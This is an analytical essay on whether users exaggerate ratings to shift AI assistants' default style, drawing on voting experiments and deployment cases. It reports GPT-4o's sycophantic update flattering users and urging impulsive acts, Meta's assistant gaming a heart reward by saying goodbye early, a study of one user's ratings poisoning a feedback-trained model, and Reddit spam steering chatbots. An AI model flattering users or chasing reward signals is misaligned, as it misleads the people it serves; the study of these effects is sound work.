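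In another way, the study may understate the problem, because the researchers put the style instructions in the system prompt, which models usually treat as more authoritative than a user's messages. They regard this as an upper limit on ordinary users' control.

Suppose our user's settings move his assistant 80% of the way from the default to his ideal, leaving a fifth of the original distance. Losses in the averaging model grow with the square of the distance, so his personal stake in the default falls to 4% of what it was. In the example where lying bothered him very little (k = 0.001), his exaggeration falls from about 0.40 to less than 0.02. Imperfect customization therefore restores the full incentive to exaggerate only for someone who doesn't mind lying at all.

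That calculation assumes his setting is meant to produce a fixed style. A setting might instead make the assistant a certain amount blunter than the default. Then, whenever the default became gentler, his assistant would become gentler by the same amount until he adjusted the setting. He would have more reason to care about the default, though still less than someone who couldn't adjust anything.

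### Personalization without a menu

Memory of earlier chats can provide the automatic personalization that defenders of the opposing view hope for. If memory is on by default, users who never pick a personality will also never turn memory off, so leaving their settings alone moves them away from the default style.

Some evidence suggests that personalization could work. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a particular person would prefer. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by as much as 36%. Training a separate reward model for each person did well, and a method that also learned from other users' choices did up to 6% better.

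One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted this user's preferences badly, but a separate model for this user predicted them well. For new users, one method needed 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on about 100,000. A regular user might reveal that much over a few months of ordinary chats, though a reaction in conversation is less clear than a choice between two answers.

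But in two of the three datasets, the users were simulated and had perfectly consistent tastes. The third came from five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, and personalization hardly helped because each of them agreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. People may disagree more about bluntness than about summaries, but personalization may still help real users less than it helped simulated ones.

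The method closest to memory looked up a user's three most relevant past choices and added them to the prompt, but it did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter model was too small to pick up subtle preferences from examples. Today's assistants use far more capable models, so this result is probably out of date. Their finding that training on individual preferences lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20% may matter more, because it gives providers a reason to limit how far they personalize.

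Memory also changes only the things an assistant has information about. If an assistant remembers that someone is a vegetarian with two children, it will suggest different dinners, but it won't necessarily become blunter. A user who has only seen gentle answers may never give any sign that he would like blunt ones, just as most Google users had no reason to think they might like Bing. An assistant could find out by occasionally trying a different style, but the user would dislike some of those answers.

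How much an assistant adapts to its user is also a default. Some people may want it to adopt a user's tone but not their politics, and others may want it to adopt neither. Pooled feedback can influence this default, so contributors could exaggerate their feedback to make everyone's assistant more or less adaptable. The shared part of a personalized system can also affect people who have their own version. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the method that learned from other users' choices was the most accurate on average, but it worked less well than a separate model for the user with unusual tastes.

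Suppose memory moves every user's assistant halfway from the default to that user's ideal. Nobody gets exactly the default, but if a contributor makes it 0.1 blunter, everyone's answers become 0.05 blunter. The average effect is the same as if half of all users had picked their ideal style from a menu and the rest had kept the default. If only 5% of users picked from the menu, the average answer would shift by 95% of the change in the default.

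For contributors who care about other people, how much of a change in the default reaches the average user matters more than what share of users keep the default. If memory moved the assistant's behavior 90% of the way to each user's ideal, only a tenth of the change would reach users, and the incentive to exaggerate would be roughly as weak as if 90% of users had left the default. That would be close to what defenders of the opposing view hope for, but only for traits that the assistant can learn about and that the provider lets it change.

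## Experiments on whether people exaggerate, and whether they care what others get

When a group averages its members' reports and lying carries no penalty, nearly everyone should, in theory, report one end of the scale or the other. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by giving each participant a target number and paying them more the closer the group's result comes to it.

### Votes that count toward an average

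De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, ran such a test with 168 students in Milan. Each session placed 21 students on a line from 0 to 20. Every student voted for a number, the result was the average vote, and students earned less the further it was from their own position. In theory, everyone below 10 should vote 0 and everyone above 10 should vote 20.

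Among students who knew that exactly one of them stood at each position, 44% of votes went all the way to the predicted end and 9% were honest. These figures leave out positions 0, 10 and 20, where the honest vote is also the best one. Full exaggeration became more common as students gained experience and saw the results of earlier rounds.

Students near the ends of the line voted for the extreme 58% of the time, and those near the middle only 23%. The theory predicts no such difference. If anything, students near the middle had more to gain, since voting 20 raises the average by 0.43 for someone at 11 but by only 0.10 for someone at 18. But the student at 11 has to misstate his position by nine points, and the student at 18 by only two. This fits the averaging model with a penalty for lying, in which people exaggerate only up to a point, so those near an end are more likely to reach it.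 A vote of 20 from someone at 19 may also be little more than rounding.

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports the laboratory test that Renault and Trannoy cited, in which people misreported less than theory predicts. Participants voted on how much of a public good to provide, and the mean of their votes set the amount. Renault and Trannoy describe the outcome as between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced. Other economists cite the same experiment as evidence that people vote strategically. Both descriptions can be right if people shift their votes toward the extremes without going all the way to them.

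Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, found a similar pattern under conditions that made strategic voting easy. In their experiment, 135 students in Cyprus played about 80 rounds in groups of five. Each group chose a number from 1 to 100, and each member earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and their own target. Members knew one another's targets and could watch the votes change on screen until time ran out. When honest and equilibrium voting would have given different results, the actual result was on average about 77% of the way from the honest result to the equilibrium one.

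### Throwing out the extremes

A company worried about exaggeration might discard the most extreme ratings. Some sports do this with judges' scores, dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest.

Discarding the highest and lowest reports may not stop people from exaggerating, and it did not keep the LIBOR banks honest. Of our five contributors from the averaging model, three want a default of 0 and two want 0.6. If everyone is honest, dropping one report at each end leaves 0, 0 and 0.6, for a default of 0.2. If the two who want 0.6 both report 1, the company drops only one of the 1s, and the default is 0.33. Neither of them gains by going back to 0.6, because the company would then drop the other's 1 and the default would return to 0.2.

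Louis and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Unless the rule uses only the middle vote, only one outcome exists that no group of voters can improve on by changing their votes together. Everyone whose ideal differs from that outcome votes for an extreme to reach it.

They then compared the plain mean, the mean without the highest and lowest votes, and the median, with 45 students under each rule. The table gives the average distance between a student's vote and the number he was aiming for.

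| Rule | All voters | Middle voter | Voters next to the middle | Outermost voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | 19.5 | 14.3 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 |

Dropping two of the five votes made almost no difference overall, although the outermost voters became slightly more honest. Only the median made people much more honest, and even then the outermost voters misreported as much as under the mean. They had no reason to do otherwise, since any vote on their own side of the middle had the same effect.

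The median also put the group's choice further from the average of what its members wanted, 11.2 points away compared with 8.5 under the plain mean. Louis and colleagues had picked sets of preferences for which the rules should give different results, so the gap would probably be smaller in a typical group. But a company that wants a default near the average of people's true preferences could end up further from that average by using a rule that makes people more honest.

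### Lying when it makes no difference

Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* that most people weren't honest under a median rule, even though it removes the reason to lie.

The 120 participants, in Karlsruhe, worked in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean of their members' proposals. The others used the median proposal for each project, rescaled so that the three medians added up to the budget. Because of the rescaling, participants can sometimes gain by lying, but in 18 of the 20 roles, a participant could do no better than vote honestly if the others did. Only 19% of votes under this rule were honest, and the share fell over the rounds.

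Most of the lies did not hurt the liar. About 60% of votes, honest or not, did as well as any vote could have done if everyone else had been honest. People whose vote decided the result were honest more often. When everyone knew the others' preferences, 42% of these deciding votes were honest, compared with 19% of the other votes. In a questionnaire, some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others.

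Even so, the average payoff per round was about 18% higher than under the mean. A median rule may therefore produce a good default while giving the company a poor picture of what people want. That matters if the company also uses the ratings to decide, for example, which alternative styles to offer.

When votes were averaged, participants soon learned to exaggerate. In the rounds where they knew only their own preferences, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Over the whole experiment, 36% of votes matched the equilibrium exactly, and 49% matched it or came close.

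Participants were much less likely to find the best lie when it was less obvious. For one set of preferences, two of the five group members could do best only by giving everything to a project other than their favorite, which the others were already overfunding. The share of equilibrium votes then fell to 11%. Under the median rule, none of the participants who could have gained from a clever lie found it.

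This suggests that far more people giving feedback on AI answers will falsely rate a gentle answer 1 than will think of ranking it below a rambling one.

### A vote with real opinions

All these experiments assigned people their preferences. A student who is shown the number 62 and votes 100 is hardly lying, but a user who gives one star to an answer he thinks is decent is misstating his own opinion, which may bother him more.

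Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, tested the question outside the laboratory. They emailed 510 students, in groups of 17, and let each group divide 100 euros between two campus projects, a bike workshop and a garden. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. The projects received the money, and voters received no payment. In all, 140 students voted, 74 of them under the mean.

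If people vote strategically, there should be far more extreme votes under the mean rule. But neither the votes nor their spread differed significantly between the two rules. Across both, only about a fifth of voters voted within a euro of either end of the scale, and some of them probably did want one project to get everything.

When asked, only five of the 74 voters under the mean said they had voted untruthfully. Four of them had exaggerated in much the way that is optimal in theory. One wanted the workshop to get 85 euros, expected the group to give it 51, and voted for 100. Under the median, where lying hardly ever helps the voter, six of 66 admitted to an untruthful vote. People may not like to admit voting untruthfully, but the votes also indicate that few did.

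By the researchers' classification, 81% of voters under the mean overestimated how much their vote would change the result, so a belief that their votes were powerless doesn't explain why the students held back.

With so few voters, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 20% of votes under the median were extreme, a sample this size would reliably detect a difference only if the share under the mean were above roughly 40%. So the experiment rules out the prediction that nearly everyone will vote at the extremes, but not the possibility that some people exaggerate somewhat.

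Several things could explain the contrast with the laboratory. The students voted only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds. They didn't know what the others wanted, and they may not have cared much whether bikes or vegetables got the money. But inexperience and ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because laboratory participants who knew only their own preferences were mostly dishonest even in the first round.

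Someone who occasionally clicks thumbs down in ChatGPT is more like these students than like the laboratory participants. He is giving his own opinion, he doesn't see other people's ratings, and nobody tells him how the default changed. In the averaging model, that would mean a fairly large k (the penalty for lying) and therefore little exaggeration. A person who rates answers every day, or a group that organizes a campaign, has more opportunity to learn what works. A contributor who thinks assistants are corrupting children's morals also has a much larger stake than someone choosing between a workshop and a garden.

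### Training a recommender

Every experiment so far gave the whole group one result. Recommendation systems, such as those in video and music apps, are closer to an assistant that adapts to each user, because they learn from everyone but give each person their own feed.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they spent on each item. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterward, nearly half the participants said they adjust their behavior on real platforms to influence what they see later. Some said they ignore things they like so that the platform won't flood them with more.

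The experiment counts against the idea that people will behave naturally once the results are personal. When a system learns from a user's reactions, he has a reason to manage them. If the company pools those reactions to train a shared model, the distortion can spread to other people's results without anyone intending it. The experiment provides no evidence that anyone distorts feedback to change what others get, because these people were trying to improve their own feeds, and pressing a button more often isn't lying.

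A settings menu avoids this problem because a user who wants blunt answers can say so directly. Automatic personalization may create it.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) presents a theoretical model of people who do want to change what others see. Each user reports preferences and receives an individual recommendation, but the system has limited data and computing power, so it keeps only a simplified picture of everyone's tastes, which can leave out rare ones. Other users can sometimes prevent this by pretending to like the neglected content more than they do, so that the system starts recommending it to the people who really want it. Under certain conditions, users as a group are then better off than if everyone had been honest.

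In this model, unlike the averaging model, even a contributor who wants other users to have what they like has a reason to exaggerate, because the system handles honest reports badly. In the admissions example, a well-off user who doesn't need to hear about Pell Grants might claim to find the information very useful, so that the assistant keeps giving it to students who need it. The companies that run these systems might even welcome such lies if they knew about them.

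The model assumes that the system loses rare tastes in this particular way, and that users know which content it neglects and coordinate well enough to help. Fans who tell one another to boost a suppressed video may manage that, but it is harder to see how someone talking to an assistant in private would learn what it fails to offer other users.

### Wanting something for everyone

There is much less evidence on whether people care what other people's assistants do than on how they vote.

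In a 2025 study with 1,000 participants, Eder and colleagues found that people prefer assistants that share their opinions. But a conservative who prefers a conservative assistant may be happy for his neighbor to have a liberal one, in which case personalization would satisfy them both. Personalization could even make the default matter less, if an assistant picked up each user's politics from their conversations.

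People probably care most about what others get on subjects where they think an assistant could do harm, such as politics, sexual content and advice to children. A parent who wants no assistant to discuss sex with ten-year-olds can't get what she wants by changing her own settings. But a survey that asks how assistants should handle such subjects doesn't show whom people have in mind when they answer. Someone who says that an assistant should stay neutral on abortion may be thinking of his own chats, of society or of nothing in particular. Researchers would learn more by asking separately what he wants for himself and what he wants for everyone, and then whether he would give up any time or money to get what he wants for everyone.

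The campus vote offers a little evidence of this kind. More than a quarter of the invited students voted, without payment, on other people's facilities as well as their own. But either project might have been useful to the voters themselves, and at least one voter put his own interests first. He told the researchers that he saw no reason why one project should be better for the community than the other, which suggested an equal split. But he voted to give the workshop 80 euros because he would probably never use the garden.

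This voter wanted something different for the community than for himself, and he had only one vote to express both preferences. Pooled feedback is ambiguous in the same way. If a user who has switched to "Candid" keeps rating answers, a company can't tell whether his ratings reflect what he likes or what he thinks everyone should get.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these voting experiments let participants opt out of the group's result. The two sides disagree about whether being able to customize changes how much people exaggerate, but no published experiment appears to have varied that ability and measured the effect.

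A simple version would need only a small change to the Cyprus design. Under the plain mean, some players could choose to be paid as if the group had chosen exactly their number. Those who did would have no stake left in the result. If they then voted honestly, the opposing view would be right about people who care only about themselves. If they kept voting for extremes, it would probably be out of habit or mischief, as with the voters who lied harmlessly under the median rule.

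That version can't test concern for others, because a player has no opinion about what number a stranger ought to get. Testing that requires real opinions and a real assistant. Participants would rate blunt and gentle answers, and their ratings would set the tone of an assistant for a week. Some would have to use the resulting default, while others could pick their own style. In some groups the ratings would affect only the raters, while in others they would also set the assistant for a thousand strangers who could not change it. The table gives the predictions for people who don't much mind lying.

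| Whom the ratings affect | Raters must use the default | Raters can pick their own style |
|---|---|---|
| Only the raters | They exaggerate | They are honest |
| The raters and a thousand strangers | They exaggerate | They exaggerate only if they care what the strangers get |

Exaggeration is hard to measure when nobody knows the raters' true opinions. A participant who asks for a blunter assistant for strangers than for himself may honestly want that. One solution is to split the people in each condition randomly into two halves. The researchers would tell the first half that they will draw one rater at random and give everyone the tone that person asked for, so nobody gains by asking for anything except the tone they want the group to have. They would tell the second half that they will average the ratings. Because the split is random, if the second half tended to give more extreme answers,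 the difference would be exaggeration.

The researchers could also vary the number of strangers. If raters exaggerated more for a thousand than for a hundred, as the averaging model predicts when lying has a penalty, that would suggest moving most users off the default weakens the incentive to exaggerate.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the campus vote. Reliably detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups would take about 250 people in each, and comparing that difference across conditions would take several times as many. The experiment should also run for several rounds with feedback on the results, because the laboratory participants became much less honest after a few tries.

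## Cases in which feedback changed the default of a deployed assistant

Nobody has published that experiment, but OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they let users' feedback change a real assistant.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people too much. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

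OpenAI first A/B tested the new version against the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI later explained that it had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' reactions, and relied on the users' reactions.

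The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

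As far as anyone knows, the ratings were sincere. People clicked thumbs up on answers they liked, and many people like being agreed with. The episode is good evidence that pooled feedback can change a default, but it provides no evidence that anyone exaggerated their ratings to change it.

Even the evidence that ratings influenced the default is incomplete. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The default also moved because OpenAI gave ratings a new role in training, whereas contributors can change only their own ratings. We don't know how far the default would have moved if some of them had rated differently.

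The episode also makes it harder to say what an honest rating is. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer without wanting an assistant that flatters him every day. If he clicks thumbs up, he rates the answer honestly but helps create a default he dislikes. To push the default toward what he wants, he would have to misreport his reaction by clicking thumbs down. OpenAI's remedy was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If that works, people will have less reason to second-guess their reactions when they rate.

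### Training for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test by Meta, whose chatbot lets users leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to receive one. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to this reward model, and randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

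| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so the assistant became less helpful by the experts' standards as users gave it more hearts.

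The oddest side effect was that the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the GPT-4o episode because the three versions were otherwise trained identically. For the smaller effect, the true increase in hearts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. But Meta's researchers varied how much weight the feedback received, not the feedback itself.

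Because hearts are so rare, each one counts more. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 blunt answers. At Meta's rate, ten of them get a heart. If our user leaves ten more hearts on blunt answers he finds merely acceptable, he doubles the share of blunt answers that people appear to love. If everyone rated every answer and liked half of them, his ten extra hearts would raise the total only from 5,000 to 5,010. A popular assistant gives far more than 10,000 answers, so his effect would be much smaller in practice, but each of his hearts would still count about 500 times as much as it would if everyone rated every answer. Sparse feedback probably also means more users per contributor, which strengthened the incentive to exaggerate in the averaging model.

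Hearts don't vary in strength, so a contributor who wanted to exaggerate a preference would leave more of them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they worried mainly that users rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one. They tried filtering out feedback that favored unsafe answers, found that it barely helped, and relied on a separate safety reward instead. That reward would not counteract someone who leaves extra hearts to make the assistant blunter, because a blunt answer isn't unsafe.

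*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, found that one ordinary user's ratings could change a feedback-trained model for everyone. The training tests used two small open models, and no deployed assistant is known to be vulnerable. But providers publish too little about how they filter and weight ratings for outsiders to rule this out.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

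In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. A few days later, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. According to VentureBeat, it soon appeared in every paying user's menu by default, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

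Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag over nine days, from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many people objected above all to losing the choice, and posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to talk about users' rights.

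This partly supports the opposing view. The campaigners mostly wanted to use GPT-4o themselves and didn't need anyone else to use it. If OpenAI had kept it in the menu from the start, they might not have campaigned.

But the protest also changed the default for everyone else. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 itself warmer because people had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that this change met with its own backlash. When announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from the paying users who missed it had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. Even users who had never heard of the campaign and preferred the more formal GPT-5 now had a warmer assistant unless they changed the settings.

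OpenAI kept the restored GPT-4o option for about six months. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second backlash, partly over the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The campaign has continued. In October, the Chinese article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that one petition had reached 23,930 signatures. Supporters had also asked OpenAI to release the model's parameters so that others could run it, and more recently to at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded. The article calls the August 2025 restoration the movement's only victory. It was the only one for the model itself, but the warmer defaults that followed were arguably a larger success because they reached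 far more people. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will also leave the API, the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models, on January 14, 2027.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked GPT-4o. A petition from February 2026 objected that free users couldn't choose it and that paying users had to switch back by hand because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. If a provider drops an option because few people pick it, the default can eventually lead to the alternative's removal.

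The retirement of GPT-4o gives even a self-interested user who has customized his assistant some stake in the default. In the averaging model he had none, because he could keep his own style. GPT-4o's fans kept their version for half a year and then had to use its successors. If a user expects to be back on the default for half of the next two years, his stake is about half of what it would be if he had never left. That is still small compared with the stake of someone who cares about a million strangers, and it matters only if he barely minds lying. His stake is also smaller for tone than for whatever else people valued in GPT-4o, since OpenAI kept its style settings when it retired the model.

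A provider can also override a user's choice of model while that model is still available. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to other models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said the switch happened one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model only when asked. People who had picked GPT-4o therefore sometimes got answers from another model, on the subjects where GPT-4o's warmth mattered most to them.

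### Protesting or rating falsely

Users who want a different default can complain openly or distort their ratings. Complaining doesn't require lying, and it can change things that ratings may never affect, such as whether a model stays in the menu. It worked quickly in August 2025. But it takes much more effort than clicking a rating, and the company can see who is complaining and ignore them. After OpenAI introduced the switching system, it held a question-and-answer session on Reddit. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, but OpenAI's staff answered only a small fraction of the comments.

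People may also exaggerate their grief or outrage in posts because, as Lai notes, they are writing for an audience. If a company judges opinion by the number of angry posts it sees, a small group can seem large. The petition has about one signature for every 40,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, and the campaign won its main victory before most of the signers had signed.

A group of that size could in principle leave more hearts than Meta used in training. Meta's training data contained 100,000 replies with hearts, and 24,000 people leaving five each would produce 120,000. Meta may have drawn its examples from a much larger pool, and a sudden surge of hearts from the same accounts would be easy to spot. Still, a movement that can organize a petition could probably coordinate false ratings too.

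There is no documented case of users falsely rating an assistant's answers to change its default. The Chinese account of #Keep4o describes petitions, screenshots of canceled subscriptions, a flood of comments on Altman's livestream, and a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes, but no plan to rate GPT-5's answers falsely. More recent campaigners have also protested openly. The November petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI not to retire Standard Voice Mode on December 11, but to keep it alongside the newer Live Voice.

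The known organized attempts to steer chatbots use methods other than false ratings. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and marketing agencies that filled Reddit, especially a biohacking forum, with promotional and fake posts so that ChatGPT and Google's AI search would repeat their claims. Marketers can check whether this works by asking the chatbot about their product, while someone who submits false ratings gets no such confirmation and may have to wait months for the next model.

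The lack of documented rating campaigns is some evidence that they are uncommon, because a large one would need public instructions that somebody would probably notice. It is much weaker evidence that individuals rarely give false ratings, because only the provider can see the ratings, and one person's false thumbs down looks the same as a sincere one.

### Whether review makes exaggeration pointless

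A provider doesn't have to accept what its feedback favors. If reviewers check every change and reject the bad ones, exaggerating may achieve nothing.

OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec shows how indirect a contributor's influence on the default can be. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four candidate answers to each prompt and explaining their rankings. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

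OpenAI cautions that it had already trained this model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how well the written rules match what people want.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or as impractical. They considered risks that participants hadn't thought about, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 Model Spec included several clarifications based on this public input.

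A participant who ranked every gentle answer last would have had little effect, because a change also required other people to disagree with the rules in the same direction and reviewers to like the resulting proposal. OpenAI also chose the participants, so a group of activists could not simply sign up. The objection is largely right for the subjects in this survey.

Protection against dishonest feedback is weaker for tone. OpenAI is more willing to accept public proposals about rules lower in the Model Spec, and tone is near the bottom. Reviewers can judge whether a proposal is sensible, but they can't easily judge whether the people behind it were honest. If a change is harmless and its only justification is that users want it, reviewers have to rely on what users reported.

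The GPT-4o update went through review too. Experts had doubts, but OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it. OpenAI has since committed to treating personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and it has added sycophancy tests to its launch process. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but a sycophancy test won't detect changes that break no rule, such as the default becoming a little blunter or gentler than most people would like.

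The checks may also depend on the same feedback as the training. Meta's heart-predicting model forecast which versions of the assistant would get more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier A/B tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it, together with tests of factuality and safety, to block any version predicted to get fewer. A group that distorted the hearts would then influence both the assistant and one of the tests that the assistant has to pass.

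Review probably limits how far feedback can move the default. A flattering assistant that alarmed people lasted less than a week, so a contributor can't expect an extreme result to survive, but can still hope for a modest change that nobody reverses. Later updates suggest that such changes happen often. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and a better conversational flow, and wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback" on such matters. OpenAI didn't specify whether this feedback consisted of ratings, written comments or public complaints, so we can't tell which a contributor would need to influence.

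### Several defaults instead of one

OpenAI's survey report also mentions future work on multiple defaults that reflect different perspectives and values. This could reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose half of the contributors want a style of 0.6 and half want 0.2. A single default of 0.4 leaves everyone 0.2 away from what they want. Offering both 0.6 and 0.2 as defaults would give each group what it wants, leaving it no reason to distort its reports.

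That fails if contributors want to change another group's default. Someone who thinks gentle answers make people soft would want to rate answers in the gentle group to make its default less gentle. The company would have to decide who may give feedback on which default, and people's own choice of group would be a poor guide if they joined to interfere.

A developer that offered multiple defaults would have to ask new users which one they want or guess it for them, and contributors might then try to influence the guesses. Multiple defaults would help most with traits like tone, since few people mind how a stranger's assistant sounds, and least with politics and sexual content, where participants disagreed most with the Model Spec.

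### Ratings from people who have customized

Users who customize ChatGPT still appear to contribute to its training. OpenAI may train on any conversation that a user of its consumer services rates, and its help page lists no exception for people who have changed their settings. It also uses information from custom instructions to improve its models, for example by teaching them to follow such instructions without overdoing it. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts unless the organization opts in, so their users get models shaped by other people's feedback but usually add none of their own.

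How a customizer's rating affects the default depends on whether OpenAI's reward model accounts for the style he has chosen, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Suppose our user has switched to "Candid" and clicks thumbs up on a blunt answer. If the reward model accounts for his style, his rating mainly improves "Candid". If it doesn't, the rating counts as evidence that people like blunt answers in general, and he unintentionally makes everyone's assistant a little blunter.

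Customizing also removes some ratings of the default. Suppose 100 people rate gentle answers, 60 with a thumbs up and 40 with a thumbs down. Half of the dissatisfied people then switch to "Candid" and stop rating gentle answers. Approval rises from 60% to 75%, because 60 of the remaining 80 raters like the default, though neither the default nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. A company that looked only at these ratings would conclude that its default had improved. It might then make the default even gentler, which would be worse for the 20 dissatisfied people who never found the settings.

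A company could correct for this by counting how many people leave the default and which styles they choose. Otherwise, a user who customizes has a new reason to distort his ratings if he wants to help people who still use the default, because his honest opinion of gentle answers no longer reaches the company.

But he also has fewer chances to give gentle answers a thumbs down, because the "Candid" setting mostly keeps him from seeing them. He would have to turn it off from time to time or keep a second account for rating, and few people would go to that trouble over tone. Easy customization can therefore discourage exaggeration even among people who still care what others get, because they rarely see the answers they would want to rate down.
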